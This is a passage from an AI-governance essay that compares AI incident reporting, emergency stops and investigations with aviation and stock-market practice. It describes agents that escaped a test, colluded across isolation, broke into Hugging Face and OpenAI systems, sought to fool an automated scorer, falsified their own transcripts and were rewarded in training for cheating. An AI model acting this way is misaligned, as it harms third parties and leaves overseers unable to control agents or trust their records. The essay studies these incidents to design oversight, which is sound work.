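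OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. As with the United crew's escape before the TWA crash, a smaller failure came weeks before the serious one, and outsiders heard too little to learn from it. The two AI incidents involved different mistakes, though, so an early report on RubyGems might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

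### What GovAI proposes

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations for the American and European rules:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
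5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly from some penalties.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without any argument about deception or market release. Reliable attribution matters because every reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A company could also avoid a duty to report by not looking for incidents, so LawAI would require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

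Sharing lessons would have saved the passengers on TWA 514. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but not to other developers whose models may have the same fault. Several large developers have a voluntary agreement to tell each other about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

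LawAI also wants frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models (large, general-purpose models), including those still in training. If training methods become more efficient, a model below SB 53's 10^26 threshold could soon be more capable than today's best, and the law would not cover it. The broader duty is especially important for self-improving systems, because part of their work is finding more efficient training methods.

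Some of these changes have already been proposed. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the experts he appointed recommended that California widen the reporting requirement and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature has not yet voted on these recommendations. In Congress, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders. He introduced it on 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill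 Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

OpenAI also supports a stronger California law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company asking for mandatory monitoring of models in training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. It would not obviously fit a model that copied its own weights to a rented server, because the model would not have breached a third party's security.

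### Too many reports

If developers must report near misses too, officials may receive more reports than they can read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer's agents carry out five million tasks a day and try to get around a restriction in one task out of 10,000. That makes 500 near misses a day, or 182,500 a year, from one company. NASA receives fewer reports a year from all of American aviation. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers' own staff already face a heavy load of automated alerts.

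Most of those 500 would share a few causes, however, so a developer could report each cause with a count. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause, as Gomez and colleagues explain. A law could also require urgent reports for a few severe events and periodic summaries for the rest, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. They argue that a wide definition is reasonable as long as each report takes little effort.

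Grouping gives the developer some discretion, because someone has to decide that 182,500 events had the same cause. LawAI's proposal leaves even more to the developer's judgement. It would require developers to report some events however minor they turned out to be, including any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case where a model gets around its developer's controls. Beyond these, developers would report near misses and whatever else they thought important for public safety or national security. Officials would need a way to check those choices, such as reviewing a random sample of the logs.

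### Leaked security details

A good report on a break-in explains how the agent got in, and a criminal could use that information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from their test through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Publishing that flaw before a fix existed would have put every other user of the software at risk. A government office that collected hundreds of such reports would also be an attractive target for hackers.

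This is a strong case against publishing everything immediately, but not against reporting. Security researchers usually tell the maker of faulty software first and publish after a fix is ready. LawAI similarly proposes confidential alerts to exposed developers and anonymised findings for everyone else. SB 53 is more secretive, since the public gets only an annual summary. Too much secrecy can also prevent useful outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena note that academics and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions about the attack on Hugging Face, and could do so only because OpenAI had described it publicly.

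### Self-incrimination

A company that reports a failure may be giving evidence to the people who will sue it. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had already published a technical report on the attack and let outsiders investigate. Its spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. Bonta's case is about how OpenAI ran its tests, and a frank report should not shield a company from such a case. But a lawyer at a rival company might well conclude that publishing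 less is safer.

American companies, unlike their employees, have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. A legislature can therefore compel them to report, but it can't as easily make them candid. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests having developers pay a deposit, which they get back gradually for taking part in good faith. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies less protection, because a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing but the company can still be fined.

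The aviation rule covers honest mistakes that people report quickly, but not crimes or accidents. An AI safe harbour with the same limits might protect a developer that reported an agent's failed attempt to leave a test, but not one whose agent had broken into another company. Hugging Face and Medicare could still seek compensation.

It would also help to separate the office that receives reports from the one that punishes, as the FAA did by having NASA receive them. In California, the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, also has access to incident reports. A neutral body could also take confidential reports from individual engineers, who may know of a near miss before their managers do. SB 53 already protects some employees from retaliation, and Newsom's experts want to extend this to contractors and former employees.

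Aviation's condition of five years without a violation is reasonable for a pilot but would not transfer well to a company running thousands of agents. The company might not go a month without a violation, so it would lose its protection almost at once and have less reason to report the next failure. A better condition would be that the developer had fixed the problems it previously reported. To apply this condition, officials would also have to check the repairs, as GovAI recommends.

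## Stopping a system and limiting emergency powers

After a failure, officials may have to decide whether to stop the system before anyone knows what went wrong. A law that gives them this power has to specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need, what the order covers and what ends it. Aviation regulators mostly use their own judgement, while stock exchanges have rules that halt trading automatically.

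### The first 737 MAX crash and the decision to keep flying

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX was a new model with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A faulty sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down.

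Eight days later the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. By then it had also decided that Boeing would have to change the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

In December FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, more than 15 fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people in about 30 years, in a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The estimate appears in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019.

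The committee accuses the FAA of gambling with the public's safety, but the estimated risk looks less alarming over the few months before the fix. If 15 crashes are spread evenly across 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years of service. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months add up to roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 2 percent.

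That figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS activated by mistake. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about the test. If one pilot in 10 had responded wrongly, the same calculation would have given a chance of about 20 percent.

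Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft after the Lion Air crash. In February 2019, FAA officials described that crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

### Who grounded the aircraft, and when

China grounded the MAX on 11 March and Indonesia followed about nine hours later. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. These regulators knew little about the cause. The EU agency's stated reasons included its lack of direct access to the investigation and how unusual it was for a new model to have two fatal crashes within six months.

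That evening the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, said it saw no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded it the next day because satellite data showed possible but unproven similarities between the crashes, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The United States did the same a few hours later.

Boeing had called Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, that morning. It showed him the two flight paths overlaid and told him that a part found in the wreckage indicated the wing flaps were retracted, which is when MCAS can activate. Bahrami went to the acting administrator's office and said the fleet had to be grounded. The data the FAA had waited for came from the company whose product was in question. An AI regulator could be even more dependent on the developer, because the developer's logs may be the only record of what its model did.

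Even then nobody had proved the cause. The FAA's emergency order of 13 March, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), refers only to the "possibility of a shared cause". Under American law, the head of the FAA can issue such an order, effective immediately, if they decide that an aviation emergency requires it.

The deadly delay in grounding the Boeing MAX was the four months between the first crash and the second. The further three days before the American order killed nobody. Boeing had needed to show that the MAX was safe before airlines could fly it, but after the first crash, at Lion Air, the FAA let it keep flying unless data showed that it was dangerous. This decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since the full investigation took a year, but the FAA already knew the software needed changing and was betting that pilots could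 cope until it was fixed. An AI regulator would be making a similar bet if it let a faulty model run because the developer had promised a patch.

### What the order stopped and how it ended

The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date. It banned flights by American airlines anywhere and by all airlines in American territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Airlines could apply for permits to fly without passengers to a storage site or for repairs, and Boeing could make test flights for the redesign. Both crashed aircraft were 737-8s, but the FAA also grounded the 737-9 because the designs were nearly identical.

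The American grounding lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors and does not activate repeatedly. On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted the ban and required new flight-control software and revised crew procedures. Airlines also had to complete pilot training and maintenance before carrying passengers. For American aircraft already built, an ordinary safety rule requiring the repairs replaced the emergency order (FAA, 2020, *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*).

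Boeing and the FAA also found faults unrelated to the crashes. In about 12 places, bundles of electrical wire were too close together, which in rare cases could have caused pilots to lose control of the aircraft. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with updated software, although simulator tests had shown no such problem. A long stop gives people time to find hidden faults. But it can also continue long after the original fault is repaired, so officials should have to explain which new faults are serious enough to extend it.

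### Automatic stops in the stock market

On 19 October 1987, known as Black Monday, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost more than a fifth of its value in a day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, then introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large fall. The present triggers, which the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out, depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has dropped since the previous day's close:

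- At 7 percent, trading stops for 15 minutes.
- At 13 percent, it stops for another 15 minutes.
- At 20 percent, it stops for the rest of the day.

From 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close, only the 20 percent trigger applies. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports only one market-wide halt before 2020, on 27 October 1997. As COVID-19 spread, the 7 percent trigger stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Nobody had to decide whether the selling was justified, and because each halt lasted only 15 minutes, an unnecessary one would have done little harm.

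A known threshold may also speed up the fall. A trader who expects trading to stop at 7 percent has a reason to sell at 6 percent, while selling is still possible. In 1997 a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered a half-hour halt. The Dow fell another 200 points within about 25 minutes of reopening, and the exchange closed early. The exchanges later proposed much higher thresholds out of concern that early halts might spark panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. China introduced halts at 5 and 7 percent in January 2016. On January 7 the market hit the second threshold within minutes of reopening after the first halt, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

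In March 2020, by contrast, none of the four halts led to a second one at 13 percent. Prices might have fallen just as far in 1997 and 2016 without the rules, so these cases don't prove that thresholds hasten selling, but they suggest that setting two thresholds close together is risky.

AI developers could respond to a known threshold too. If five reported incidents in a month froze a company's training, its managers would have a reason after the fourth to finish the current run quickly or to look less hard for a fifth. Having someone outside the company count the incidents would help.

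The American market also shows that a fixed trigger can become too strict over time. Share prices had risen so much by the time the exchanges replaced the 350-point trigger that it was only about 4 percent of the index. A trigger set at a fixed number of AI incidents would likewise become too easy to reach as people used AI more. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or spread of a harm, as banks do with fraud losses. If a developer's agents normally try to get around a restriction in one task out of 10,000, a sudden rise to one in 1,000 could trigger an automatic pause, however many tasks they run.

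### What to stop when an AI system fails

Officials could stop any of several things, and each would harm different people.

| What stops | What continues | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release or public use | Training and internal use | Customers who rely on the model |
| Training | Use of finished models | The developer, and people waiting for a better model |
| Approval of successors | Use of current models, perhaps including the faulty one | Users, if the repair is itself a successor |
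| Access to computing | Work in other data centres | Everyone else who uses the same data centre |

In the pharmacy example, stopping the labelling software would force 4,000 shops to write labels by hand. That would be slow, and pharmacists who were out of practice might make more mistakes than the software. Officials could instead let shops keep using the software if a second person checked every label. But if an unreleased model broke out of a test, banning its release would do nothing, and officials would have to stop the test or the training.

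The more a stop costs, the more evidence officials should need before ordering it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspected fault would do $50 million of harm a day if it were real. A stop that cost $2 million a day would be worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above 4 percent. Closing a whole data centre, at $40 million a day, would be worthwhile only if the chance was above 80 percent. Neither stop requires proof. Officials could order the cheaper one on the first day and the more expensive one only if the evidence got stronger.

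If a model helps build its successors, an order that names only that model will not cover any successor with the same fault. Officials could do what the FAA did with the 737-9 and cover every model that shares the suspected cause, including those the failed model helped train. They would also need an exception like the one for Boeing's test flights, so the developer could run the model in isolation while repairing it.

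### Accidental and hostile incidents

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidental and hostile incidents. In an accidental incident, for example, many AI systems might react to each other too fast for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that automatically cut the connection between the systems, since this usually ends the problem and operators can restore the connection quickly. In a hostile incident, a system works against the people trying to control it. Officials would take increasingly severe steps, each requiring more senior approval, and keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

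The proposal also sorts responses by severity:

- Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Examples are closer monitoring and isolating the system.
- Class 1 measures restrict wider infrastructure, for instance by shutting down groups of data centres or cutting parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

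Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. At the lower levels, a circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. After any stop, operators should restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keep them there until they have checked that the threat is gone.

The proposal leaves out how officials would detect an incident and verify what kind it is, which may be the hardest part. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and people still disagree about whether those agents were defying their instructions or following them too well. At Class 0, isolating the system is a sensible first step in either case, so the distinction matters more when someone wants to reconnect it. Until investigators know the cause, it would be safer to apply the stricter test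 for hostile incidents.

Gomez and colleagues argue that three conditions together justify escalating an AI incident before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. The third was partly true of the MAX, since Boeing knew about its test pilot's slow response while the FAA relied on an estimate that did not account for it. For a self-improving system, the time to intervene may run out by the time the next generation arrives.

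### Keeping the evidence

A badly planned stop can destroy the evidence that investigators need. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, many companies delete old logs automatically, and a developer that retrains a faulty model may overwrite the only copy of the version that failed. A stop order should therefore require the developer to suspend deletion and to save the model's weights, its instructions, the logs of its actions and the records of how it was trained. If the model helped build successors, investigators will need copies of those too.

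Unlike plane crash investigators, investigators of an AI failure can run an exact copy of the failed system again. But a copy of a dangerous model is worth stealing, so someone has to store it offline and record who has access.

Regulators should also have to keep their own records. The House Transportation Committee asked the FAA for its internal messages about the December risk estimate, but the agency refused. In February 2019, an FAA office drafted a review that found MCAS fully compliant with the rules. The agency never finished the review and let the committee's staff read the draft only remotely.

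### Higgs's ratchet

An emergency power lets officials stop a system quickly by skipping the usual steps. The FAA's ban on the MAX took effect the day it was signed, while the ordinary rule that ended the ban was proposed in August 2020 and not finalized until November. The danger is that governments keep such powers after the emergency is over.

The American economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government expands in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but not all the way back to where it would otherwise have been. He called this a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. For example, employers started withholding income tax from most Americans' wages during the Second World War and still do. The expansion also leaves behind laws, officials and a public used to the new powers, which make the next expansion easier. When President Franklin Roosevelt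 closed the country's banks in 1933, he relied on a 1917 law against trading with wartime enemies.

Governments have given up a great deal of emergency power, which is evidence against Higgs. The US government took control of the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, but was below 12 percent by 1948. The small remaining increase fits Higgs's theory, though it is hard to say how much of it the war caused, because governments also grow as countries get richer and voters ask for more.

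The MAX grounding doesn't fit the theory well, since the FAA lifted the ban when the repairs were ready. The agency used its power again in January 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, killing no one. It grounded the affected aircraft the next day and began letting them fly again about 20 days later. Both orders applied to named aircraft with a fault that engineers could repair, so people could tell when the emergency was over, whereas a power to stop "dangerous AI" would have no such end point.

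### Limits on emergency powers

Expiry dates are the most direct limit, but they work only if renewal takes some effort. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Stock exchanges have also run their circuit breakers under temporary rules. According to an exchange filing published by the SEC, the exchange extended its pilot programme to October 2020 and then to October 2021. Renewal there came with some scrutiny. Before the March 2020 trading halts, the SEC had asked for a task force to review the mechanism, and it later asked the exchanges to study the halts.

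An expiry date can also end a stop too early. If the MAX order had lapsed after 90 days, the aircraft could have returned to service with the same software. For AI, it might be better to let a stop continue until the developer meets stated conditions. Officials would have to publish new reasons for the stop every 30 days or so and get a legislature's approval after several months.

Companies can challenge a mistaken order in court. Anyone with a substantial interest in the MAX order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. If a new AI generation took ten days, a developer barred from building successors could miss six generations before the filing deadline, so AI orders would need a faster hearing. H.R. 9917 sets a deadline for officials to reconsider a shutdown order but none for the court.

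Judges can do little to review an order that gives no reasons. The FAA's order, published in the government's official journal within five days, set out its legal authority, the evidence and the conditions for ending it in about two pages. Officials could publish the same information when they stop an AI model, and keep the details of a security flaw in a confidential annex for the court.

Compensating a developer whose system is stopped is harder to justify. Having to pay would make officials take the costs of a stop seriously, but it would also use taxpayers' money to reward a company for its own failure. American courts have generally not required the government to pay when it stops a dangerous product. The case for compensation is stronger for those who had no part in the failure. A hospital might lose computing time because it shares a data centre with the faulty model, or officials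 might stop a rival's model as a precaution and then find it to be sound. The developer responsible for the failure could compensate the hospital. A public fund could compensate the rival, since no company is at fault for the officials' mistake.

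## Investigating the cause

Stopping a system gives investigators time to find out why it failed. Their answer affects other systems too, because legislators usually write new rules to address the official cause.

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. If the pilots should have seen each other, the remedy is better training. If the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway, it should move the route. If the crews lacked equipment that shows nearby aircraft, Congress could require it. Each explanation has some truth in it, but each puts the burden of the remedy on someone different, so the Army, the FAA and aircraft owners all had a reason to prefer one explanation over another.

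National loyalties can influence investigators. After the second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopian investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because Boeing is American, agreed that the MCAS software had pushed the nose down. They disagreed about why a sensor had failed. The Ethiopians concluded that electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture were the cause, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. The NTSB also thought the Ethiopians had written too little about the pilots' performance. On the disputed points, each country's investigators favoured the explanation that put less blame on their own side. That doesn't make either of them dishonest, but it is a good reason to involve more than one country in an investigation.

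### How aviation investigators work

Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The country where the accident happened leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it may not assign blame or liability. Police and courts can do that separately.

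The investigators also have to be independent of the regulator, which may have helped to cause the accident. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because the department also contains the FAA. The separation mattered after the Washington collision, because an inquiry run by the FAA would have had to find the FAA itself at fault. The NTSB determined that the FAA had caused the collision by letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and by failing to act on data and recommendations (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

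The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it relies on outside experts. It makes manufacturers, airlines and unions "parties" to an investigation, and they supply engineers and records. Parties may propose conclusions, but they may not send lawyers. Boeing's engineers, for example, can explain how a system works, but only the board decides the cause. A manufacturer facing lawsuits still has an incentive to influence what its engineers tell the board, so the board needs enough experts of its own to notice when an explanation is incomplete.

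Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the inquiry. In the United States, the NTSB may not publish a cockpit recording but can release a transcript. Courts may not admit the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can use the investigators' factual findings. A company can still lose in court, as OpenAI might in California, but it has less to fear from helping the board reach a conclusion.

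The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer those addressed to the department. The board then rates the answer, publishes the rating and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient acts or the board closes the case. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of the more than 15,000 recommendations it has issued since 1967. That figure probably makes the board look more effective than it is, because the board counts a new paragraph in a manual the same as expensive equipment, and a change made ten years late the same as a prompt one.

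### What happened after the Washington collision

Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months if possible. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to investigate a major crash. It took four years to investigate TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996.

The board reached its findings on the Washington collision in 363 days. WTOP News' *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) describes them. The helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and planes landing on one runway. A very similar near miss had happened in 2013, and in 2023 the FAA had refused a supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport. The FAA began keeping helicopters and planes apart soon after the crash, fixing the most obvious problem before the final report.

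Congress was slower to act. Sam Graves, who chairs the House Transportation Committee, wanted to see the board's report before deciding how to proceed, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). The Senate had already passed a bill in December 2025 that would have required aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. The board had recommended these receivers since 2008. In February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House.

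Graves and his Democratic counterpart said their own bill addressed all 50 of the board's recommendations. WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that the board published a side-by-side comparison showing where the bill did not. The House passed a bill in April by 396 votes to 10, but the two chambers were still negotiating in late July. Ryan's *NTSB* (2026) reports that in September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including the agency's position on requiring the receivers.

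The independent finding meant that legislators could not present a weaker bill as the investigators' own advice without being contradicted, though it did not settle the political dispute. Because the board has no power to make rules, it can recommend what it thinks is safest without first negotiating over cost. But others can ignore its recommendations for years, as they did with its advice on the receivers.

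### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI investigated its own agents, with help from outside experts including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report and 44 days after the attack ended.

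The reviewers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not use the main model involved, which was an unreleased research model, and they could not look through OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report.

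The reviewers' findings depended heavily on how many records they had. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. The reviewers traced a random sample of the agents' messages back to their authors and realised that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the reviewers had roughly 30 percent of it. They received a nearly complete set of about 1,300 transcripts only on the third visit, in mid-August. They then discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They would have missed this if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned.

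Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and a few considered alerting a human, but none did.

The two reports differ on some important points:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The outside review |
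|---|---|---|
| What did the agents want? | Solutions to their test tasks | Mainly a way to fool the automated scorer |
| Did they falsify records? | They tried, but did not affect the logs that graders and monitors read | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts, though only in small, obvious trials |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Little evidence that they did | Rare and weak signs, the clearest aimed at Hugging Face |
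| Why did it happen? | Impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, after training had rewarded similar behaviour | Impossible tasks and a shared message board; training was out of scope |

According to the outside review, the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out what to submit, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. An early account in Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

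The evidence for this is suggestive but inconclusive. An AI model sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and the reviewers did not have time to check its work carefully. It found that about 60 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. But 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy. Developers could hide the answers better if the agents wanted answers. But if the agents wanted to fool the scorer, the same behavior could occur in any test a model thinks it can influence, including an approval test for its successor.

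The disagreement over falsified records is harder to explain. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different records from the ones the company gave the reviewers. Neither team had to resolve the disagreement, and the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out.

### A rare accident or a missed warning

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own evidence partly supports this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents were apparently much more likely to look for a way around a task when they could not complete it.

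But OpenAI also reports that agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software store since May, and that an internal team noticed some of this activity that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing this, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity shut the store down on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access. The company then rebuilt the store and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these events as warnings that the company missed. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

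OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

The right rule depends on which account is correct. If the attack was a rare coincidence, better test design might be enough. If staff overlooked warnings, a legislature could require developers to stop a test after certain alerts. If the system learned the behaviour in training, regulators would need some say over training, which is the most intrusive of the three options. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence for all three accounts, but it chose which one to present as the explanation, and nobody outside the company has checked the evidence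 on training.

### What the outside review could not settle

The reviewers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. Several important subjects were out of scope:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
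- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked;
- what happened after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that investigating the agents' behaviour and its roots in training could take weeks or months. It suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. This would resemble the preliminary report in an aviation investigation, which has the advantage of being clearly distinct from the final report.

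Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't have this worry because Boeing cannot decline an investigation, whereas an AI developer can. GovAI points out that even the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent inquiry.

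### What investigators need for a self-improving system

A crash investigator examines one aircraft built to a known design. But if an AI system helps build its successors, the fault may have started several generations before the system that failed, so investigators need records that go back at least that far.

**A register of which system built which** should list every model that supplied code, training data or grading for a later one. Developers can easily lose track of their models. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Faults can also pass between models without any training. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

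Investigators need every version of the tests given to each successor, records of failed attempts as well as passes, and a log of everyone and everything with permission to edit the tests. A pass means little if the model cheated, as in the training example above, or if an earlier model wrote the test. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as who approved a change and what safeguards were supposed to be in place. These could show whether a person had a real chance to refuse.

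If a developer keeps a copy of every generation, investigators can search for the one where a fault began. Suppose the 55th successor in a series fails, and each generation that has the fault passes it on. Investigators could test a copy from the middle of the series, then look at earlier generations if it has the fault and later ones if it doesn't. Each test roughly halves the number of candidates, so six tests would find the first faulty generation. Investigators could not do this if the developer kept only the latest model. The method also fails if the fault comes and goes between generations, or if the test can't detect it reliably.

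**Logs that the system cannot alter**

OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the systems around it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. A developer can reduce this risk by sending logs to a separate machine that accepts new entries but lets no one edit or delete old ones.

Investigators need a way to analyse the records without relying on a model under investigation. The reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident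 that they would have noticed if it had.

They had little choice but to use AI, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. If each transcript contained five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one. Reading all 1,300 would take that person about 160 years of full-time work.

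It would be better to use models from at least two other developers, with no shared ancestry, and have people examine the passages where the models disagree. Investigators could also plant known falsifications in the records to see how many the models find. For this to work, a government would have to arrange access to other developers' models before a failure and keep track of which models had helped to build which.

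### Objections to an AI investigation board

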